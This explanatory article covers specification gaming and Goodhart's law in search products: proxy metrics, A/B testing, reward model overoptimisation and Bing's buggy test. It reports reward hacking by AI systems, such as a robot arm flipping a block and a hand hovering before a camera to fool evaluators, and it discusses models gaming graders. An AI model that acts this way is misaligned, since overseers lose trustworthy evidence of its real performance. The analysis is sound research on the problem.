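# Specification gaming in search products: how measured success and answer quality come apart

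## How search answers are made and what "quality" can mean

In AI research, specification gaming means that a system satisfies the literal objective its makers gave it in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Companies like Google judge a search engine by quantities they can count, such as clicks, queries, user votes, citations, or scores on a fixed set of test questions, and they choose which version to release partly from those counts. Any of these counts can go up while the answers stay the same or get worse. The explanation depends on how a search product makes an answer and on what people mean by a good answer, since they mean several things.

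### From a ranked list to a written answer

An ordinary search engine produces a ranked list of web pages. Google's guide for website owners divides this process into three stages. First, programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and download what they find. Indexing software then analyses the text and images, groups pages with similar content, picks one page to represent each group, and stores the results in a database called the index. When somebody types a query, the engine finds matching pages in the index and orders them by hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location and language. The searcher sees links with titles and snippets of text, and then has to open some of the pages, compare them, and decide which to believe.

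Generative search adds a final step to this process, in which a language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to produce more of it) writes an answer from the retrieved web pages. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual pipeline. After the user enters a query, a retrieval system, which can be an ordinary search engine, fetches pages that probably contain parts of the answer. The software then puts the query and the retrieved text into one prompt, with an instruction to write a self-contained answer from those sources. The model's answer usually includes citations, each linking a statement to its source page or pages.

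The AI Overview, the generated answer that Google shows above its search results for some queries, follows this pattern with some additions. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), a customised version of Gemini, Google's language model, works with the company's existing ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a store of facts. Google's documentation page *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, describes more of the steps. The system starts from the ranked results, checks that they are relevant to the query, and passes snippets from them to the model. The model may also run related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. In an example from Google's guide to generative search, a question about how to fix a lawn full of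 weeds might lead to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The model writes its response from the results of all these searches, and then cites pages that support the information. Before the answer appears, automated checks compare its claims with web results and other sources. They also hold the answer back if, for example, the topic lacks reliable consensus.

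Citations matter a lot to this design. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes them as intended to let a reader trace every claim to a specific retrieved source. This tracing can fail because the retrieved page is wrong or the model misreads it. The sentence may also not come from the page at all, since *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a generative engine can draw on what the model learned in training, on retrieved pages, or on a mixture. And if Google's order of steps is literal, and the system writes the answer before adding citations, then a citation shows which page the system matched to a sentence, which may not be where the sentence came from.

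When a search engine writes an answer instead of listing pages, it makes claims, most of which are either true or false. A ranked list can be badly ordered, and the pages on it can contain falsehoods, but the list itself makes no claims. Older measures of search quality mostly score relevance, giving more credit to an engine that puts relevant pages near the top. Kirsten and colleagues note that such measures work for ranked lists but do not carry over directly to a single written response, which has no ranks.

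### Why companies use proxy measures

The target of a search product is a correct and useful answer to the user's question. A proxy measure is something a company can count and uses in place of the target.

The obvious reason for using one is scale. Google processes more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to The Indian Express' *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, or about 14 billion a day. If only one search in ten produced a written answer and a person needed two minutes to check it, checking one day's answers would take nearly six million people a full working day. Checking one answer per query would not be enough either, because language models have a random element and two people who type the same query can get different text.

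Even for a single query, it can be hard to observe whether an answer is good. *Search evaluation at Google* (Huffman, 2008), written by the engineering director in charge of that work, gives the example of the query "olympics". The user may want news, medal counts, the homepage of the International Olympic Committee, or the history of the games, and the company has to guess which of these the user has in mind. Users know what they are looking for, but they usually search because they don't know the correct answer, so their reaction is weak evidence of whether they got it.

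Huffman says Google responded by measuring changes on samples of queries. He imagines an engineer who proposes moving every page whose title starts with the letter T up three places, and who offers some queries where this helps. These examples prove very little, because nearly any change to a search engine improves some searches and harms others. A change has to be judged by its overall effect on a representative sample, and somebody has to decide what that sample represents. When Google tested a more aggressive use of synonyms, the change looked quite positive on a plain sample of the affected queries. A sample weighted by how much the change would affect users showed that it had gone much too far, treating "small" and "big" as synonyms in Chinese. The choice of weights changed the result even though nobody had yet tried to game the measure.

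Google measures search quality partly through human raters, whom it trains to judge how well results fulfil a search request, often by comparing two sets of results side by side. Their ratings probably reflect quality better than clicks do, but they are still a proxy, because a rater is not the person who searched and may not know the answer either.

The standard way to measure how real users behave is the A/B test, which shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and compares what they do. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, engineers turn a new feature on for a small share of people, usually starting at 0.1 percent, while a control group goes without it. Google says elsewhere that it picks the people at random. The engineers then compare the groups on a long list of metrics, such as what people click on, how many queries they make, whether they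 abandon a query, and how long they take to click on a result. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ only in the feature and by chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow. A clear difference in behaviour is therefore very likely an effect of the feature. A version often does better on some metrics and worse on others, so the company also needs an overall evaluation criterion, which is the measure or weighted set of measures it uses to decide which version to release. In 2023, Google ran 16,871 of these live experiments and 719,326 quality tests with raters, and made 4,781 launches.

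An A/B test can give a company strong evidence that a change to its search product affected clicks, but concluding that the change also affected the correctness of answers takes a further argument. Clicks and correctness can differ even when nobody has tried to raise clicks. Goodhart's law describes the kind of failure in which trying to raise clicks widens that difference. Evidence that clicks and correctness differ is therefore not enough to show that trying to raise clicks caused the problem.

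### Several things "quality" can mean

An invented example helps to distinguish the senses of quality. Suppose somebody asks a search engine, "Does the ferry to Carrick Holm run on Sundays?" The correct answer is yes. The operator added one Sunday sailing this spring, out at ten and back at four, and passengers have to book.

A claim is correct if it is true. "Yes, it runs on Sundays" is correct, and confirming this requires checking the facts, for example by phoning the operator.

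Support, or grounding, means that the page cited for a claim states or implies it. Checking this takes only the answer and the page, not any knowledge of ferries. Support is therefore much easier to check than correctness, and software can attempt it, which partly explains its popularity as a measure. *Generative Search Engines* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the two usual ways of scoring it. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they stand next to.

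An answer is complete if it contains what the user needs to know. A bare "yes" is true but omits the need to book, so a user who acts on it may not get on the boat.

Quality can also mean that the sources are credible. A boat operator's own site is a more credible source on its timetable than an anonymous forum post. But the more credible source can still be wrong about a particular claim. The operator may have forgotten to update its site, and the forum post may come from a passenger who took the boat last Sunday.

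Perceived utility is how helpful an answer seems to its reader, which a company can easily measure by asking. A false answer that is fluent and confident, such as "no, there is no Sunday service", may well score as high as the true one, because the reader has nothing to compare it with.

Usefulness for the user's task is a separate quality. If the user wants to be on the island for a nine o'clock church service, a true, complete and well-sourced answer about the ten o'clock boat may be little help unless it leads her to look for another way across. She finds out later whether the answer helped, and the search company usually can't observe the outcome.

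Of these senses, correctness and usefulness make up the target, and completeness is hard to separate from usefulness. Support, credibility and perceived utility are better thought of as evidence about the target, of varying strength. (One can of course want support for its own sake, since a reader who can check an answer depends less on the company.)

Google and the British competition regulator both distinguish between whether an answer is correct and whether its sources support it. Google's documentation, as quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, lists automated checks of whether sources support individual claims separately from accuracy evaluations against benchmarks. For AI Mode, its more conversational search product, Google describes training that rewards the model for statements that are likely to be accurate "and also backed up by inputs". The Competition and Markets Authority's *Publisher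 conduct requirement* (2026) lists how Google monitors the accuracy of attribution and how it approaches factuality as separate items for the company to explain.

### Correctness against support

An answer may or may not be correct, and the page it links to may or may not support it, which gives four cases. In each case, the user asks about the Sunday ferry, gets an answer with one link, and opens the link.

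| | The cited page supports the answer | The cited page does not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **True answer:** "Yes, it runs on Sundays" | The link goes to the operator's current timetable. The reader finds the Sunday sailing and now has a good reason to believe the answer. | The link goes to a page about car fares. The reader finds nothing about Sundays, learns that the citation is bad, and may discard a true answer. |
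| **False answer:** "No, there is no Sunday service" | The link goes to a two-year-old travel blog, or to a joke article about a captain who refuses to sail on the Sabbath. The reader finds the claim and comes away surer of a falsehood, unless the date or the tone gives it away. | The link goes to the page about car fares. The reader finds nothing, learns that the citation is bad, and has reason to look elsewhere. |

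Opening the link shows the reader whether the page supports the answer (the column), but not directly whether the answer is true (the row). If the page supports the answer, the reader still has to judge the page by its date, its author and whether it is satire. If the page has nothing on the subject, as with the page of car fares, a true answer and a false one look the same. A page that contradicts the answer is more informative, but it shows only that one of the two is wrong.

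Google warns on its help page for AI Overviews that they "can and will make mistakes" and advises checking important information in more than one place. That is the right advice for the bottom-left case in particular, because checking the cited page will not reveal the error, but checking a different page might.

The bottom-left case does happen. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues recount how an AI Overview advised people to put glue on their pizza, after the system had taken sarcastic material from the internet as fact. A reader who checked the source would have found the advice there. Google says it has since changed AI Overviews to keep out satirical and misleading content and to appear less often for "data voids", which are searches for which the web has little good material.

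A little arithmetic shows how the two senses interact. Let *s* be the share of claims that have support, *r* the share of supported claims that are true, and *u* the share of unsupported claims that are true. Then

correctness = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

If *r* and *u* stay fixed, more support makes answers more correct only when *r* is larger than *u*, meaning that claims taken from the cited pages are true more often than unsupported claims. One would normally expect this. But on a topic where the web is full of old timetables and the model has better information from its training, *u* can be larger than *r*, and tying the model more closely to its sources would make its answers less accurate.

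Correctness and support can also move in opposite directions across a whole product. In an invented example, 100 claims from an old version of an engine include 72 that are true and supported, 8 true but unsupported, 10 false but supported, and 10 false and unsupported. In the new version, the counts are 60, 30, 5 and 5. Correctness has risen from 80 percent to 90 percent, while support has fallen from 82 percent to 65 percent. A more capable model that writes more from its internal knowledge and adds loosely matching links could produce this pattern. The company can truthfully say that the product is more accurate, and a critic can truthfully say that its answers have become harder to verify, so which version is better depends on which property is being judged.

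Other senses of "quality" can conflict in the same way. If the engine drops every sentence it has trouble confirming, the share of true claims will probably rise, but the answer may lose the sentence about booking the ferry.

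## Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

If an answer is missing the sentence about booking the ferry, whether that counts as specification gaming depends on the cause. A software fault may have deleted the sentence, or the company may have tried many versions and kept the one with the highest share of true claims, which happened to leave things out. The user gets the same answer either way, so a definition of specification gaming has to include causes as well as results.

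### Specification gaming and reward hacking

The usual definition of specification gaming comes from *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which uses the term for behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In the main example, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent learned to flip the red block over, which put its bottom face on top and earned the reward without the fairly difficult task of picking up the block and placing it on the other.

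Many researchers use "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" interchangeably. It is useful to keep "reward hacking" for systems that learn from a reward signal, as this one did, because specification gaming can also happen without any training.

Krakovna and colleagues blame the objective, not the learning algorithm, which did what its designers rewarded. A fuller objective would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Designers can easily forget one of these requirements. Such an omission matters more with a stronger algorithm, which can find an intricate trick that a weaker one would miss.

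Designers can avoid writing down every requirement by asking people to judge the results, but this has a similar weakness. In another of the DeepMind examples, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, which made the human evaluators think it was grasping the ball. This is closer to a search company's situation, because its raters and users also judge an answer by what they can see of it.

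An unexpected solution can also be a good one. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, surprised experts in its match against Lee Sedol with a move that turned out to be pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place that move on the same spectrum as the flipped block, and say they have no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution. Both scored well, so the score can't separate them, and one has to know what the designer wanted.

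### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Economists and social scientists encountered this problem well before AI researchers did. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a paper on monetary policy, that a pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A central bank might notice that growth in some measure of the money supply usually comes before inflation. If it bases policy on that measure, lenders and borrowers change what they do, and the relationship weakens.

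The American social scientist Donald Campbell arguably described this problem before Goodhart. He held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. This goes further than Goodhart's claim because it includes harm to the process as well as to the measure. When a school teaches only to the test, the scores are no longer good evidence of learning, and students probably learn less too.

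The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audits of British universities that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a stronger claim than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency. A measure may remain quite good if a company optimises it gently.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. If a search company uses clicks as a proxy for correct answers, there is a Goodhart effect only if the company's efforts to increase clicks make them a poorer guide to correctness.

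### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law, which often occur together. In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Suppose a company tests many ranking formulas, each on a different small sample of users, and releases the one with the best result. The winner is probably a good formula, but it probably also had a lucky sample, so it will do less well after release than in the test.

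The extremal variant concerns scores outside the range where anyone has observed how they relate to quality. Among answers of 50 to 200 words, the longer ones may be better because they have room for details such as the need to book. If the company therefore keeps making answers longer, it will end up with 2,000-word answers in which the timetable is hard to find. The company may have fitted too simple a rule, such as a straight line to a curved relationship, or the relationship may change altogether at extreme lengths. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) also use length as their example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and mention seeing optimised models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

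In the causal variant, an engineer raises a measure by changing something that affects the measure but not the goal. Users tend to click on results that look relevant, so clicks are correlated with relevance. If the engineer removes the text snippets under the links, users have to click to find out what a page contains, and clicks may well go up even though the results haven't changed. According to Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, one can recognise this variant because it appears when someone intervenes to raise the measure and goes away when they only choose among existing options. A company that compares versions its engineers built for other reasons is therefore safer from this problem than one whose engineers know that clicks decide the release and build versions to raise them, though a version without snippets may still turn up by chance.

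In the adversarial variant, people with other aims react to the measure. Once publishers learn that a search engine ranks pages higher for repeating the words of the query, some will repeat those words on pages with little information about the subject, and repetition stops being a sign of relevance. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases with a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

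The distinctions matter mainly because the types of error have different remedies. For regressional error, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing a proxy that correlates more closely with the goal. For extremal error, it recommends settling for a high proxy score that is not too extreme, and for causal error, checking that the proxy causes the goal. Against adversaries, the post suggests keeping the proxy secret, but it offers little assurance that this would work against very capable ones.

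*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the post, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection looks historically right, since Goodhart was concerned with attempts to control an economy, not with random error. But the regressional variant's simple mathematics helps separate what noise can explain from what it can't.

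### Choosing the best of a hundred versions

Suppose each version of a search product has a true quality *Q*, and an A/B test gives it the score *M* = *Q* + *E*, where *E* is error. *Q* and *E* are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About one version in six therefore has a quality above 1, and the errors vary as much as the true qualities do.

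If a version scores *M*, what quality should the company expect? *Q* and *E* have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so the total gives no hint about which of them contributed more. Their expected values, given *M*, must be equal. Since they add up to *M*, each is half of it:

E[*Q* | *M*] = *M*/2

(Here E[ ] means the expected value, not the error.) Gao and colleagues give the general formula, which replaces the one half with Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*E*)), the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. If the error had a third of the variance of quality, the factor would be three quarters.

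Now the company tests 100 versions and releases the one with the highest score. Because the variances of *Q* and *E* add, *M* has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the released version scores about 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5 on average. Its true quality averages half of that, about 1.8. The same calculation works for other numbers of versions.

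| Versions tested | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Average quality if the company could choose by *Q* itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

In this example, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 versions gives the company a product 1.8 better than average, compared with 2.5 if it could see quality directly. But a manager who takes the noisy score of 3.5 at face value thinks the improvement is twice as large as it is, and the overestimate grows with the number of versions. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this kind of divergence cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, with the advice "just use Bayes", which here means halving the score. The two claims are compatible because the company can't avoid favouring lucky versions but can correct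 its estimate of how good they are.

The correlation between score (*M*) and quality (*Q*) also weakens among the best versions, from 0.71 across all versions to only about 0.30 among the top 1 percent by score. This happens because the top versions have similar scores, and most of the remaining differences in quality are unrelated to the score. The measure itself is the same, so the weaker correlation among the finalists does not show that it has stopped working.

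A company can check for luck by testing the winner again on new users. If *E* came from the luck of the sample, the second score will average 1.8. But retesting won't reveal error that doesn't come from sampling. If users like confident answers whether or not they are true, a version that gives confident answers will score well every time.

When a measure's error is independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score always means higher expected quality, however extreme the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that if true quality falls while the measure is still rising, such noise can't be the explanation, and the cause must be a different kind of error or another variant of Goodhart's law.

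### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy could make things worse at all. They compare policies, a policy being a rule for what to do in each situation. For a search company, each version of the product is a policy. Let *J*₁(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns according to the proxy, and *J*₂(π) what it earns according to the true objective. The pair of objectives is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

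*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

In words, a move from π to π′ improves the proxy and worsens the true result.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that rewards only a clean attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Rewarding the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, even though it still ignores the kitchen, because no change that raises the score can reduce the number of clean rooms.

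Safe proxies like that one are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all possible policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true objective or if one of the two rates every policy the same.

The reason is fairly easy to see because a search company can mix versions by showing them to random shares of its users. Suppose one version is best on both clicks and correctness, and another is worst on both. Mixtures of these two cover every level in between. Suppose a third version gets as many clicks as a mixture with 60 percent of the best version, but is only as correct as a mixture with 40 percent of it. Compared with a half-and-half mixture, the third version gets more clicks and gives fewer correct answers, so clicks are hackable. This can be avoided only if each version matches the same mixture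 on both measures, in which case clicks and correctness rank all versions identically. With a fixed, finite list of versions, however, unhackable proxies that differ from the true objective always exist, though a company would need to know a good deal about the true ranking to find one.

Nearly every measure in search is therefore hackable, but Skalse and colleagues point out that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They call their own definition arguably too strict, because it counts policies that no realistic process would find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, instead compares policies with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving for a self-driving car. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.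 *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. For a search company, the natural base policy is the version already in use. If that version is of average quality, a company that picks the best-scoring of a hundred candidates is usually not reward hacking by this definition, because the winner is usually an improvement.

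### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues studied how true quality changes as optimisation gets stronger. Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so they treated the scores of a reward model as the truth. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used it to label 100,000 comparisons between answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of them. They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against these proxies while tracking the gold score.

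They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, which leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model step by step. They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is how far the new distribution of answers is from the original one, and wrote *d* for its square root. For best-of-*n* the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which grows slowly, from about 3.6 at *n* = 100 to 5.9 at *n* = 1,000.

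The gain in gold score, *R*, followed these curves:

Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes how fast quality rises at first and β how quickly the damage builds up. For best-of-*n*, setting the slope to zero gives a peak at *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond the distance where the gain reaches zero, the optimised model is worse than the one the researchers started with.

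Suppose, for illustration, that α = 1 and β = 0.25. Choosing the best of 10 answers then gives a gain of 0.83. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 147 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, even though the proxy score is then the highest of the three. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted their results up to 60,000 well.

Larger proxies and more training data reduced overoptimisation. A penalty on the KL divergence, a common safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues think the decline after the peak is mostly extremal Goodhart. As optimisation continues, the language model produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from, so the proxy scores them less reliably.

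These experiments are from 2022 and used models that are now very old. They treat the score of another model, the gold model, as the truth, so they cannot detect when it is wrong about what users need. Gao and colleagues mention this limitation, and note that the people who supply preferences may choose options that only appear to match what they want. A search company that trains on votes therefore has to worry about both the gap between the reward model and the votes and the gap between the votes and a correct answer. The curves describe only the first gap.

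The general shape of the curve has held up, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov and colleagues, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The paper measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

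In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much further one can safely optimise with more preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 360,000, the square of 600, raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 40 percent. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted the data about as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to using noisy comparisons to choose from a series of normal draws, which is close to the problem of the hundred versions.

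Other work has replaced the assumption that errors are normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the law depends critically on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is merely useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

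Tails matter because they affect the most likely explanation for an extreme score, such as 20. If quality and error are both normally distributed, the most likely explanation is that each contributed ten. If huge errors are rare but much more common than a normal distribution predicts, the most likely explanation is an ordinary version with an error of about 20. A crude numerical example shows the same effect. Suppose everything is as in the table above, except that one version in 1,000 has a logging fault that adds ten points to its score. The winner's average true quality is then 1.1 with ten versions, 1.6 with a hundred and 1.0 with a thousand. Testing a thousand versions instead of a hundred makes the product worse because the company is then likely to find a faulty version and release it.

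*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. This makes sense for search, where fluent wording can hide the fact that an answer is wrong. The paper cites *Catastrophic Goodhart*, whose subtitle states that limiting the KL divergence does not mitigate heavy-tailed errors in the reward. If so, a company can't rely on staying close to its old product, since even a small change may exploit a large error.

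### Telling a gap from gaming

The definition of specification gaming from DeepMind mentions the objective and the purpose, and Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect adds the cause. Together they give three conditions for calling a gap between a measure and quality a case of gaming:

1. The product meets the literal objective, so the measure is high or has gone up.
2. The product fails the purpose behind the objective.
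3. Optimisation of that objective produced the result.

The company with a hundred versions had a score of 3.5 and a true quality of 1.8, so it overestimated its success. But it doesn't meet the condition about purpose, because users got a better product.

The causal condition is the hardest to establish. Skalse and colleagues count as optimisation any search process that tends to move towards higher proxy reward, even if it never reaches an optimum. But one has to show that the result would not have appeared without that process, or at least that the result gets worse as selection gets stronger, and this requires a second measure that nobody optimises. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses such a measure in small test environments, where the agent receives a reward while the researchers track its performance on a measure hidden from it. The equivalent for a search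 company might be a sample of answers that people check for correctness and that plays no part in release decisions.

Optimisation in search can come from at least three sources. One is a trained model, as in the Lego example. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, including behaviour that satisfies a grader without making the answer true.

A product team that chooses versions by A/B test can end up with a misleading product even if nobody on the team wants one. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law as mistakes of over-optimisation, which can happen without an adversary. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), by Thomas and Uminsky, argues that the online environment and current business practices make such failures worse. The number of tests probably contributes too. Google runs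 thousands of live experiments a year, so even a slight tendency to prefer changes that raise the metrics without helping anybody could add up.

Publishers are the third party, and unlike the others, they don't fail at any purpose of their own. A publisher who wants visitors and gets them by filling a page with the right keywords has succeeded, but this undermines the purpose of the search company, which used keywords as a sign of relevance.

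Bugs are harder to classify. A software bug can make results worse while raising a metric, as once happened with Bing's ranking. This is only a gap between the metric and quality, because nobody was optimising for anything when the bug appeared. It becomes gaming if the company keeps the buggy version because of its good numbers, even unintentionally. For example, a company that tests a thousand versions and automatically releases the top scorer will tend to pick one with a logging fault that inflates its score, if there is one, even if nobody ever notices the fault. Krakovna and colleagues treat bugs in much the same way. In one case, a simulated robot that should have learned to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulator. They see the underlying problem as the designers' false assumption about the simulator, which the robot could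 exploit, rather than the bug itself. At a search company, the false assumption would be that only better results can raise the metric.

If an engine tells a user that there is no Sunday ferry because the operator's page is out of date, the answer fails its purpose, but it is an honest factual error that optimisation did not produce. Optimisation may, however, produce a pattern of errors. If training rewarded an engine for lucky guesses and did not penalise bad ones, the engine could have learned to guess whenever it lacks evidence. A single wrong answer isn't enough to tell which of these has happened.

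Finally, suppose a user compares two answers that nobody has tuned to win votes, and votes for the false one because it sounds more certain. A company should want to know that the vote is bad evidence of correctness, but this is again only a gap between votes and correctness. The finding that answers can win votes with irrelevant citations also shows only a gap. Gaming starts when the company trains on such votes, or uses them to choose its models, and the product's answers become more confidently phrased or include more irrelevant links as a result. The robot hand in front of the camera was a case of gaming because the evaluators' mistakes had become part of its training.

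### Whether the term needs a learning agent

One could object that most standard examples of specification gaming involve a machine that learns, and that neither a product team picking the version with the most clicks nor a search engine that has already been trained is such a machine. On this view, the term is a metaphor when applied to a release process, and a slightly unfair one, because it suggests trickery where there may have been only a bad choice of metric.

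The people who introduced the term did not restrict it in this way, though. Krakovna and colleagues begin with King Midas and a student who copies somebody else's homework to get the right answers. The student is able to learn, but her copying is gaming because she hasn't learned the material. Skalse and colleagues include universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

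Best-of-*n* selection is a better reply than any of these examples because nothing learns during the selection. The proxy learned from data beforehand, and the language model does not change. Somebody simply generates a number of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. True quality still rose and then fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. A team that releases the top scorer in a series of A/B tests is selecting among product versions in the same way, and can fail in the same way.

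The objection has some force against the narrower term "reward hacking", since the remedy depends on whether a model or a team did the optimising. If a model learned to satisfy a faulty reward, its makers can correct the reward and retrain it. But if a team chose a bad version because it got more clicks, retraining the model leaves the release rule in place, and the team may well choose another bad version for the same reason.

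## Clicks, queries and sessions as measures of success

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Among those users, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent.

Bing executives' two main long-term goals were the engine's share of all search queries and its revenue per search, and many project teams had incentives to raise both. Anyone who judged the test by these goals alone would have released the bug.

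### How worse results raised both numbers

One reason for the rise is that people often try again when their first query fails. Suppose the user who wants the Sunday ferry types "Carrick Holm ferry" and gets pages about other islands. She adds "timetable", then tries the operator's name, and the engine counts three queries for one question. Retyping the same words can't explain much of the rise, because a count of distinct queries treats consecutive repeats within half an hour as one.

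Revenue also rose because the bug spoiled the ordinary results, which made the ads more relevant by comparison, and users clicked on them more. Kohavi and colleagues don't divide the extra revenue between the two causes, but it can be roughly estimated. If queries rise by 10 percent and revenue by 30 percent, revenue per query rises by about 18 percent (1.30 / 1.10 ≈ 1.18). The extra queries alone would have raised revenue by only 10 percent, so the ad clicks were probably the larger cause.

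Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, takes in more money for a while, and then starts losing customers.

This test was randomised, so it is strong evidence that queries and revenue can go up because a search engine has got worse. It doesn't show that they usually do, since few changes are as bad as this bug. But it was enough to rule out using either number alone to decide on releases. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if these were good criteria, Bing should "intentionally degrade quality".

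Revenue per user can still be a sensible criterion for other products. Microsoft's property site, MSN Real Estate, had a "Find a home" box that sent visitors to partner sites for a fee. The company tested six designs of the box, and the best one raised revenue by almost 10 percent. Someone who clicks on the box presumably wants to look at homes, so revenue tracks usefulness fairly closely. On a search page, however, paid links compete with unpaid ones, so the company can earn more when the unpaid ones are bad.

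### Why Bing chose sessions per user

To find a better criterion, Kohavi and colleagues broke the number of queries into parts. They define a session as a period of activity that begins with a query and ends with 30 minutes of inactivity. If *U* users make *Q* distinct queries in *S* sessions during a month, then

*Q* = *U* × (*S*/*U*) × (*Q*/*S*)

since *U* and *S* cancel out. In words, queries per month equal users per month, times sessions per user, times queries per session. Bing's executives wanted the product to grow, but the three factors mean quite different things.

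An A/B test can't say anything about the number of users, because the design of the test fixes it. If Microsoft splits users evenly, each version gets about half of them however good it is. (A large imbalance usually points to a bug in the test.)

Queries per session should generally go down, because people want to finish their task quickly. But the number also falls when people give up after one try. Kohavi and colleagues say that Bing should minimise it subject to the user completing the task. This is right but hard to apply, because the company would have to know whether the user succeeded. They would prefer to count queries per task, since one session can contain several tasks, but they use sessions because tasks are hard to identify in a log.

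Sessions per user should go up when people are satisfied with a search engine, because they come back. Bing made this measure a key part of its overall evaluation criterion. Revenue gains can count too, but only if sessions per user and similar measures don't fall.

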